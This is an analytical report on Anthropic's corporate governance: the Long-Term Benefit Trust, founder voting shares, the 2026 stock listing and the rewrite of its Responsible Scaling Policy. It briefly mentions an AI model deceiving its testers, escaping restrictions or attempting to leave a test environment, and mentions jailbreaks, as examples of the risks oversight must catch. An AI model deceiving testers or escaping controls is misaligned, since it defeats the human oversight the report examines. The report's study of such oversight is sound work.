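The Trust's power comes from its Class T share, which elects directors but has almost no financial value. The share at first let the Trust elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic phased in this power because it thought a young business worked best with few people to consult, and because it wanted a chance to correct mistakes before the trustees controlled the board.

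Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes for the website AI Lab Watch, obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware. His article *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) gives July 2024 as the date for the second seat and November 2024 for the third. According to a passage of the charter quoted in the article's discussion, the Trust would gain its majority on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Rapid fundraising brought the date forward by two and a half years.

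The share also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain major actions. From July 2024, for instance, they were to have five days to intervene before anyone sold or transferred stock carrying half or more of the votes. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trustees can block important decisions, but Anthropic's 2023 account mentions only advance notice.

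### Terms, removal and access to information

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views, but the trustees make the final choice. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search.

Trustees' terms are renewable in practice. Neil Buddy Shah has chaired the Trust since 2023, and two other founding trustees stayed for more than two years. Morley and colleagues say the short terms ensure that trustees are often re-evaluated by their peers. Trustees depend on their colleagues for renewal, whereas members of the imaginary dam board depend on an outsider. This protects a trustee from the company but not from her colleagues. If a simple majority decides renewals, two trustees could end the third's service within a year when the Trust has only three members,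 as it did for a long period.

Neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor the lawyers' account describes a way to dismiss a trustee before her term ends. The other trustees could let the term run out. In a serious case, someone with the right to enforce the trust could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to remove her.

The trustees may request any information or resources that are reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, for example, or to avoid expense or effort that is clearly unreasonable and far exceeds the benefit. The trustees could therefore probably obtain the full results of a test for dangerous capabilities, with customers' names removed. Morley and colleagues do not explain who settles disagreements over what is reasonable; at OpenAI, the Foundation's own board does. Anthropic's safety policy also promised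 the Trust a quarterly report on how well the company was following the policy, including any failures.

### What trustees and directors owe

The Trust has the same purpose as the company. According to the lawyers' account, trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances profit with its mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. A trustee who wanted the safest option regardless of other considerations would be going beyond this duty. By contrast, OpenAI's directors may not consider profit at all on safety and security issues.

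The directors the Trust elects owe the same duties as other directors of a public benefit corporation, and do not have to follow the trustees' instructions. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" about advanced AI.

Suppose the trustees believe that a new model needs another month of testing, and the board is about to approve its release. The trustees can ask for the test results and tell the directors what they think. If a director they elected votes for the release anyway, they can replace her, but the vote stands. Her successor would also have to use his own judgement, and might agree with her. Replacing directors is therefore a poor way to stop one release, though it is a reasonable response to a board that keeps ignoring warnings.

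The Trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes from the company's 2026 prospectus, but it can elect a majority of the board, which chooses the chief executive. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. The Trust had not elected any directors at the time. A board with a majority of Trust appointees could legally dismiss Amodei, but it would face the same danger as OpenAI's board, that staff might leave with him.

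### Appointments from 2023 to 2026

- **2023:** Anthropic named the first trustees. They were Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl, who ran the development charity Evidence Action; Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US.
- **December 2023:** Matheny left to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work.
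- **April 2024:** Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.
- **May 2024:** Anthropic announced that the Trust had elected its first director, Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, left the board.
- **2025:** The Trust elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to the company's board. The trustees also chose a new colleague, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Anthropic said he would help it deal with AI's effects on international security.
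- **21 January 2026:** Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, became a trustee. Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms, Anthropic (2026) announced.
- **13 February 2026:** Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House, joined the board. Anthropic did not say who had appointed him.
- **14 April 2026:** The Trust elected Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic said that Trust appointees now formed a majority of the board.
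- **22 May 2026:** Kreps left the board.
- **By autumn 2026:** Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar on the Trust.

### Delays and the lost majority

The Trust reached a board majority 13 months before the charter's deadline, so Anthropic kept its public promise of a majority within four years. But the Trust was slow to use its power to elect directors. Stein-Perlman wrote that the Trust had planned to elect its first director in September 2023, which would make Kreps about eight months late. It could have elected a second director from July 2024 but did not elect Hastings until 2025. It reached its majority about 17 months after gaining the right to one.

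It was also unclear how Anthropic counted the majority. The board had seven members in April 2026, so a majority required a fourth Trust appointee besides Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, who were known. In the discussion of his *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman guessed that the fourth was Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister. He believed the Trust had gained control of her seat in November 2024 and left her in it. But if Anthropic had counted her, the Trust would already have had a majority when Hastings joined, with three of the five directors.

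Liddell is the more likely fourth appointee. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) read the certificate, which Anthropic had amended shortly before October, and placed Liddell in one of the Trust's four seats. Both Amodeis held seats that ordinary shareholders control.

The Trust's appointees were a majority of the sitting directors for less than six weeks. When Kreps left, the Trust had three appointees on a board of six, and his seat was still empty in early October. Under the certificate that loops read, the chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split the Trust's three directors from the other three. The trustees could have restored the majority by electing one more director.

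The trustees had also been slow to fill their own seats. After Christiano left, only three of the five seats were filled until Fontaine joined in 2025. Bernanke's arrival brought the number of trustees to four, although a later comment under Stein-Perlman's article listed only three and left out Cuéllar.

Part of the delay has an innocent explanation. Few people understand advanced AI and are willing to give up any financial interest in Anthropic, and Matheny and Christiano both left for reasons connected with their other work. The phased design also deliberately gave the Trust a small role at first. But none of this explains why a board seat stayed empty for so long as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted its draft registration statement on 1 June, ten days after Kreps left.

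### The shareholders' power to change the Trust

From the beginning, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects stockholders. The Trust was an experiment, and Anthropic wanted a way to change it if it failed. The trustees could also agree on changes with the stockholders. Until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the company's directors, the trustees could agree on changes with the directors instead.

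Anthropic at first said only that the failsafe needed a "supermajority". The 2024 charter gave the figures. Stockholders could meet the threshold by either of two routes, and neither counted any votes attached to the Class T share:

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by group | More than half of the founders' voting common shares, of the Series A preferred shares, and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of Series A, and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
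| One combined vote | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |

The separate votes always needed the founders' support, but the combined vote needed it only if they held enough shares to block it. If they had 20% of the votes, the other shareholders could have reached 75% without them but not 85%, so the higher threshold would have given the founders a veto over both routes.

Changing the Trust's rights in the charter also required approval from 75% of the board. With five directors, that meant four votes, including at least two of the Trust's three appointees. Stein-Perlman thought this gave strong protection against changes to the charter, but not necessarily against changes to the separate trust agreement. By October 2026, loops had found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement.

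Stein-Perlman worried mainly that stockholders might never need to use the override. Trustees who know they could lose their powers may avoid decisions that investors dislike. In 2024 he wrote that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders opposed. A commenter doubted that Amazon and Google would invest billions in a company that might pause its work for years. Others answered that investors sometimes accept a real chance of losing everything, or that Amazon and Google may have thought a pause unlikely.

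Israel replied more directly, in a passage of TIME's article that a commenter quoted, that Amazon and Google had no voting shares, so they could neither elect directors nor count towards the supermajority. This kept two of the investors with most to lose from a pause out of the vote. They could still pressure Anthropic because they supplied its computing power, much as Microsoft could pressure OpenAI. Stein-Perlman himself did not think the Trust should have unlimited power, since somebody might need to step in if it collapsed or acted illegitimately. He later tentatively came to see the voting thresholds as reasonable.

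### Secrecy about the trust agreement

The trust agreement sets out how trustees serve, what they can ask for and who can sue them. For three years outsiders had to rely on summaries by Anthropic and its lawyers. Stein-Perlman argued that publishing the agreement would do the company little harm unless the terms were weak, and suggested that Anthropic could at least let an independent auditor read it and report on it.

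Secrecy alone is only modest evidence that the terms are weak, because private companies rarely publish such contracts. Stein-Perlman had also distrusted the charter, and when he read it he found no major problems. But Anthropic had often cited the Trust as a reason to believe it would put safety and the sharing of AI's benefits ahead of profit, and a company that asks the public to rely on a legal document has a stronger duty to publish it.

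The Trust's governing terms were still undisclosed on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz. Four days later, Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the Trust's powers for investors. Older complaints that nobody outside the company knows how shareholders can overrule the Trust therefore apply to the period before that filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the new rules that the founders and employees together can overrule it. A company is liable for false statements in a registration statement, so the filing's description is better evidence than a blog post. However, it is still a summary, and a court would go by the wording of the agreement.

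### Who can enforce the Trust's duties

The agreement gives the power to enforce the Trust to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough. Stein-Perlman first feared that this gave the company an easy way to undermine the trustees. He later reported that an independent person had told him the arrangement was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, but he had not confirmed this.

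Even on that reading, stockholders' right to sue works better against some failures than others. If trustees tried to force the company to abandon a profitable product, stockholders would have a reason to sue and could argue that the trustees had ignored the financial half of the balance. Stockholders would have much less reason to complain if the trustees left a board seat empty or stopped reading safety reports, and managers might even prefer such neglect. The people most likely to suffer from it have no right to sue under the terms Morley and colleagues describe.

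A charitable trust would have had a public enforcer, as OpenAI's charity does. Anthropic's Trust probably could not qualify as charitable in its present form, because part of its purpose is to protect a balance that includes stockholders' profits. The company could instead have named an independent enforcer, as Delaware's purpose trust statute allows, and paid for that person's lawyers.

### Trustees' experience of technical AI safety

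Anthropic said in 2023 that its trustees had experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Stein-Perlman counted Matheny and Christiano as the two AI safety experts, and both had left by April 2024. Their successors as of summer 2026 were specialists in national security, law and economics. Mowshowitz calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the directors known to be Trust appointees had made a career in AI safety either. In October 2026 the board's committee on safety and risk consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

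Anthropic has in effect replied that AI will affect much more than technology. The trustees choose directors and advise on risks to society, and a former central banker may understand a threat to employment better than an engineer. Some newer members also have relevant experience. Cuéllar helped lead California's working group on advanced AI models, and Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. A commenter pointed out that Bernanke endorsed a book which argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone.

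This reply is weakest on loss of control, the danger that a model deceives its testers or escapes its restrictions. To judge whether directors are handling this danger well, a trustee has to know which tests the company should have run and what a worrying result looks like. A trustee without that knowledge depends on explanations from the managers whose work is in question. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the trustees added a scientist on 21 October 2026. Stubbs belonged to a team that helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. He should be able to question experimental evidence, but testing AI models differs from physics. The trustees can also ask Anthropic for resources, which could include independent engineers to examine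 the company's results.

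## What the stock market listing changed at Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and $26 billion in a private sale. It joined the few companies worth more than $1 trillion, and no public benefit corporation (PBC) near this size had been publicly traded before. DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, written just before the listing, projected a value above $1.4 trillion, about 30 times that of the next largest listed PBC, the software maker Veeva Systems.

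The new shareholders bought a claim on Anthropic's profits but very little control over the company. In the months before the listing, Anthropic had changed its rules to give its seven co-founders more power, partly by reducing the Trust's power.

### The five classes of shares

Anthropic lists five classes of stock on the cover of its October filing. Two carry a claim on the company's profits, and the other three carry only voting rights.

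| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and a charitable fund | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the co-founders set up | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | No |
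| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | No |

Class N keeps some very large owners out of company votes. Google's Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares and gain a vote if Google sells them to an unrelated buyer. The charitable fund, to which Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock, also holds Class N shares.

According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, employees hold votes in Class E, one of the five classes, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An engineer who pledged most of her stock therefore has far more say on the special matters than a colleague who pledged none.

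### How the founders win with 50.1%

Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which works from the final prospectus, explains that the Class F share's number of votes adjusts so that it always equals 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally.

Suppose there are 10 billion Class A shares, and a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish the full results of its safety tests. The Class F share then carries about 10.04 billion votes. If the founders use it to oppose the proposal, they win by 10.04 billion to 10 billion even if every Class A share, including their own, backs the proposal. They would probably vote their own Class A shares against it too. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings for the seven founders that add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options.

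If Anthropic later sold 2 billion new Class A shares, the Class F share's votes would rise to about 12.05 billion, and the seven founders would still have 50.1% of the vote. Most founders' share of the vote shrinks each time their company raises money.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the Class F share, and a majority of at least four normally decides. If there is no majority, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, subject to a quorum, so the other shareholders would in effect decide.

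Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so together they own roughly a tenth of the $1.4 trillion company, but they control just over half of its general votes. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, has long objected to such gaps between ownership and voting control. It wrote a letter of concern about Elon Musk's voting control when SpaceX listed its shares earlier in 2026. The council's executive director, Glenn Davis, told reporters that it would "wait and see" on Anthropic, but that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves" (DT Next).

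Davis is right about the three board seats that shareholders fill. But giving shareholders more power would not necessarily make Anthropic safer, because many would want faster releases. Pension funds are a partial exception. They own shares in thousands of companies and must pay pensions for decades, so a disaster that damaged the whole economy would cost them far more than a delayed product.

### Who chooses the seven directors

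The board has seven seats, and press accounts differ on how many of them the Trust controls. NPR gives the Trust four and the founders, in effect, three. An Associated Press story, Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, gives a more complicated answer:

| Seats | Who chooses the director |
|---|---|
| Three | The Trust alone |
| One | The Trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent |
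| Three | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes |

The Trust's control over one of its board seats is very probably limited. Anthropic states on the filing's cover that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who will hold a majority of the authorised seats. The word "generally" leaves room for an exception. Mowshowitz, who read the full filing, calls one of the Trust's seats "trickier". Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the structure, told DT Next that a committee under the founders' control can help overrule one of the Trust's four appointments.

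The nominating committee must also consent before the Trust can remove the fourth director. Suppose he has voted three times to release a model before its testers had finished, and the trustees want to replace him but the committee refuses. The trustees can still replace the other three Class T directors, but those three are a minority of the board.

An empty seat could be just as useful to the founders, and one of the seven was vacant in late September. If the fourth Class T seat is vacant and the committee rejects everyone the Trust proposes, the board has three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would decide tied votes if his tie-breaking power survived the listing.

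However, only the Trust can nominate someone for the seat, so the founders can use the committee to block a candidate they dislike but not to install an ally the trustees oppose.

Fried said the changes had "watered down" the Trust's authority but did not "fundamentally change the governance of the company". Under the design that Morley and colleagues described in 2023, the Trust would eventually elect three of five directors without needing anyone's consent. It now elects three of seven on its own, which reduces its share of the seats from 60% to 43%.

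The second part is also reasonable. The trustees never gave orders to directors under the old rules, and stockholders could already override the Trust with a large enough vote. The Trust had also left seats empty for long periods when it could have filled them alone. The consent rule will make little difference while the trustees and founders agree, but it matters in a serious dispute, when the Trust would most need a majority it could rely on.

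### The Nasdaq exemption and the safety committee

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose or recommend candidates for a company's board. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust.

Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the nominating committee, according to The Standard. The Trust's power over the board therefore legally allows a founder to sit on the committee that can block the Trust's fourth choice. Anthropic could have kept the committee independent, and the consent rule would then have worried outsiders much less.

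The Standard does not mention, in its account of the filing, any power for the board's safety and risk committee to halt a release. The committee's members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. They can question managers and take their concerns to the full board, but if the other five directors disagreed, the committee would need formal power of its own to stop a release.

Reed Hastings, another Trust appointee, is the lead independent director. Trust appointees therefore hold several of the posts that let a director press managers for answers, even though the Trust's majority depends on a seat it does not fully control.

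### Votes needed to dissolve the Trust

According to NPR, dissolving the Trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Libnanews reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment, so a smaller change to the Trust's rights may need a different vote.

The second half of NPR's rule depends on which shares count, and the Class F share probably does not. If it did, seven founders who agreed would already have 50.1% and would not need anyone else's votes, but two accounts suggest they do need employees' votes. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust together with the employees. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes the employees' shares as tie-breakers on some corporate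 issues. Most likely, employees vote on the Trust's future through Class E and can supply the votes the founders lack.

The older rules gave investors more say, through either a combined vote of 85% or separate votes by group. The separate votes needed 75% of the founders' shares, which would have meant six of the seven founders, since they own almost equal amounts. Now a single founder can save the Trust by refusing. But if all seven agree, they need much less support from everyone else than before, and the early investors have lost their separate vote. The listing therefore made the Trust more secure against investors but more dependent on the founders.

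Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School gave NPR the example of trustees and founders disagreeing over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. He said the founders and employees could then "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights".

All seven founders would have to agree to abolish a body they had spent years presenting as proof of their good intentions, and to do so during a public argument about safety. A shareholder vote at a listed company normally takes weeks to arrange, so it would be a slow way to win a fight over one release. The vote would be more useful as a threat. Trustees who know that the founders are united may give way before anyone calls one, and the public would never learn of it.

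The employees could also refuse to help. Some have called on the company to slow down the training of new models, and those with the most Class E votes have promised large parts of their wealth to charity. They personally gain less when the share price rises, though their charities gain more. In 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board, but the board had not explained its actions. Anthropic's trustees would have a better chance with the staff if they published their reasons early and in terms researchers could check.

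### When the founders leave

If the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. So even if five founders resigned on the same day, the remaining two could keep their special votes for about another year and a half. The share can also lapse in other ways, for example if the founders dissolve Founder LLC. The employees' Class E shares expire when the Class F share does.

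After that, Class A shareholders would elect the three directors whom the founders now effectively choose. The Trust would keep its rights and might become the most powerful body in the company. Mowshowitz expects this change to come too late to matter much, because the founders will probably still be in charge when AI reaches the stage that Anthropic considers most dangerous.

Even then, new shareholders could not take over the board quickly. According to The Standard, the directors would be divided into three groups of similar size, serving staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms slow down anyone who wants to replace the directors, whether out of greed or because of a justified complaint. Most large American companies have abandoned them this century and now elect all their directors every year.

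Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who does not share its mission acquires the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. But the new holder would choose most of the directors, so the protection depends on whether those directors are willing to apply the provisions.

### Protection against a forced sale

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company as justifying this arrangement on the grounds that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic told investors in the same filing that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests over any length of time and reduce the value of their shares. The seven founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and had stayed together since, so they are arguably steadier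 guardians than a changing group of shareholders.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued instead for giving power to people with no financial stake. The founders have a very large stake. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but each would still keep $4 billion out of $20 billion.

The best case for the founders' votes concerns takeovers. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run it, his offer was so high that refusing would have breached their duties to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation may refuse such an offer, because they have to consider more than the price. The *Drakes Landing* ruling in July 2026 supports Gadinis's view.

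A hostile bidder for Anthropic would face several barriers. The directors could reject the offer on safety grounds, and the founders could vote it down. A bidder that bought every Class A share on the market would have 49.9% of the votes and no say over the Trust's directors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which cites CNBC, the company warned investors that its structure could hinder unwanted mergers, tender offers and attempts to remove directors.

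These barriers do less to prevent a sale that the founders want. In that case, the main safeguard is the Trust's four directors, since a merger generally needs the board's approval. One of those four seats depends on the nominating committee's consent.

### Suing over the balance between profit and mission

The listing made it much easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit against the mission. Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation need to own only 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to bring such a suit.

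Now that Anthropic is listed, a shareholder needs 2% of its stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 2% is $28 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, which is about one share in every 700,000. While Anthropic was private, only the 2% rule applied, and at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, plaintiffs would have needed $19.3 billion of stock. Hardly any of its financial backers could have sued alone. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table* reports that no venture capital firm owned more than 2%, and that Anthropic had told investors it wanted to keep it that way.

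Suppose a retired doctor who worries about AI buys $2 million of Class A shares. She learns that the board approved a new model after spending an hour on its likely sales and five minutes on its test results. She can sue, claiming that the directors never weighed the danger. Her $2 million stays invested in shares she can sell later. A hedge fund with the same stake could sue for the opposite reason, claiming that the directors delayed a safe product without considering the cost to investors.

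Both of them would struggle to win, because the safe harbour the court applied in *Drakes Landing* generally protects directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest. Under the Delaware Code, owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict when directors strike this balance, so the doctor could not rely on the Amodeis' billions in stock. Her best argument is the five minutes, because they suggest the directors were not informed.

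A stockholder who won such a suit would be more likely to get a court order than money. A judge could declare that the directors had breached their duty, or block a transaction until they had considered the matter properly, but would be very unlikely to decide independently whether a model is safe. By default, Delaware law does not treat an honest failure to strike the required balance as bad faith, so a company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for it. Any damages for harm to the company would go to Anthropic, as Boeing's settlement went to Boeing.

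Even a weak claim can be useful, because a lawsuit that survives the first stage can force directors to produce documents and answer questions under oath. Musk lost his case against OpenAI, but the public heard Kolter and Taylor testify. The $2 million rule also allows suits by people who know the company from the inside. NPR reports that staff hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million across 5,300 employees. Holdings surely vary widely, but many researchers must own enough stock to sue over a decision they watched the company make. Few people sue their own employer, but someone who has resigned over safety might.

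### Pressure from investors without votes

Shareholders who cannot outvote the founders can still sell their shares. Tallarita expects the share price to react if Anthropic sacrifices profit for safety, and thinks investors will then have reason to press the company. The price also matters to employees. If the board delayed a model by two months and the shares fell by 10%, employees would lose about $23 billion in total, an average of more than $4 million each.

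That loss could turn staff against the trustees or the directors who voted for the delay. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks sudden wealth will raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" inside the company. But employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Someone who has just sold $4 million of stock can afford to resign on principle, which was harder when all her wealth was in shares she could not sell.

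Anthropic's need for money creates a slower pressure. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The two November share sales would bring that to about $239 billion if all the proceeds went to the company. But it had agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of those contracts. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue over the year to September was $35 billion and growing fast, so it may be able to pay much of this from sales. If growth slows, it will have to return to investors or lenders.

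New investors would not dilute the founders' votes, but they could offer less for the shares if they expected more delays, and lenders could charge more interest. Suppliers would also add pressure. Google and Amazon have no ordinary votes on their Class N shares, but each has a computing contract with Anthropic worth about $110 billion, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses what it has ordered. During a long delay, Anthropic would have to keep paying for computers while the new model earned nothing.

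Early signs suggest that investors have not thought much about Anthropic's governance. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, but few asked about it. He believes Anthropic will choose safety over money, and thought this might put some investors off. Buyers who ignored the warnings in the prospectus may be angrier when a delay comes.

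Public investors also bring scrutiny that could help the Trust. Gadinis expects Anthropic to disclose much more information, partly because securities law requires it and partly because investors will keep asking questions. He thinks this incentive to be open could be as powerful as Anthropic's other safeguards. Shareholders can sue under federal law if a company misleads them about something important to its value, and they don't need to own $2 million of stock to sue. That gives Anthropic a financial reason to be honest about a serious safety failure.

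Disclosure to investors covers what matters to the share price. If a model tried to escape its test environment and failed, the attempt might not measurably harm sales, and managers could decide that shareholders did not need to know. The trustees have a right to ask for such information, and their power depends on using that right.

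## Competition between developers and the promise to pause

A safety board that can resist shareholders still has to consider competitors. If the board holds back a model, another company may release a similar one with weaker protections, and the public may be no safer. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to stop training models that it could not make safe enough.

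### The old promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is its voluntary policy for preventing catastrophes. It originally set out the protections Anthropic had to have in place for each dangerous ability. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, a model needed strong defences against misuse and theft if it could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. A model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme would need further protections, which Anthropic had not yet worked out.

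Anthropic called its Responsible Scaling Policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The 2023 version, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), committed the company to pause whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

The promise to pause always allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), found that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its protections if a competitor had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall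 risk and press the US government to regulate.

Few people seem to have read the promise that way. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in a discussion there of the policy's rewrite that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

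### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections. But it now only recommends the stronger security needed to protect a very advanced model from state-backed thieves, and says it cannot commit to that security on its own.

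Some promises to delay remain, and they depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or will soon, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
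| One competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The table leaves out the situation that worried Anthropic most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic may still pause in that situation, but has not promised to. Anthropic added in a later version of the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table does not cover.

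Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future protections and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

In exchange, Anthropic promised more information. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must explain why the benefits of its models justify their dangers. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades itself against them. Under version 3.0, an outside expert had to review a Risk Report only if it covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had removed important material from the public version.

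### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that a developer that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages and may achieve little. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

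Anthropic (2026) also found its danger thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections against biological weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it could not show that the risk was high either. A company that stopped development because of such inconclusive evidence would struggle to persuade anyone else to stop.

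Karnofsky adds a practical reason. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would need protection from state-backed hackers. He saw no way to protect them in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very expensive pause.

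However, Karnofsky's own account contains good evidence for the old approach. He believes the policy made Anthropic build better defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The work needed help from busy people across the company, and a written requirement helped bring them together. He hopes that public goals will have a similar effect because missing them would be embarrassing. That is plausible for a goal that takes a few engineers three months, but less plausible for one that would cost billions in sales.

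A commenter on LessWrong complained that people had discussed the rewrite at length without mentioning money. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its directors, and the rewrite relieved the company of a potentially enormous cost. His arguments may still be right, but this is a good reason to have people with no financial stake examine them, and the Trust's members were the obvious choice.

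### The board and the Trust

The trustees could advise against the rewrite but could not block it. Under both the old and new policies, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic did not mention the directors' vote or the trustees' advice in its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone objected. The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026, seven weeks before Anthropic announced that Trust appointees formed a majority of the board.

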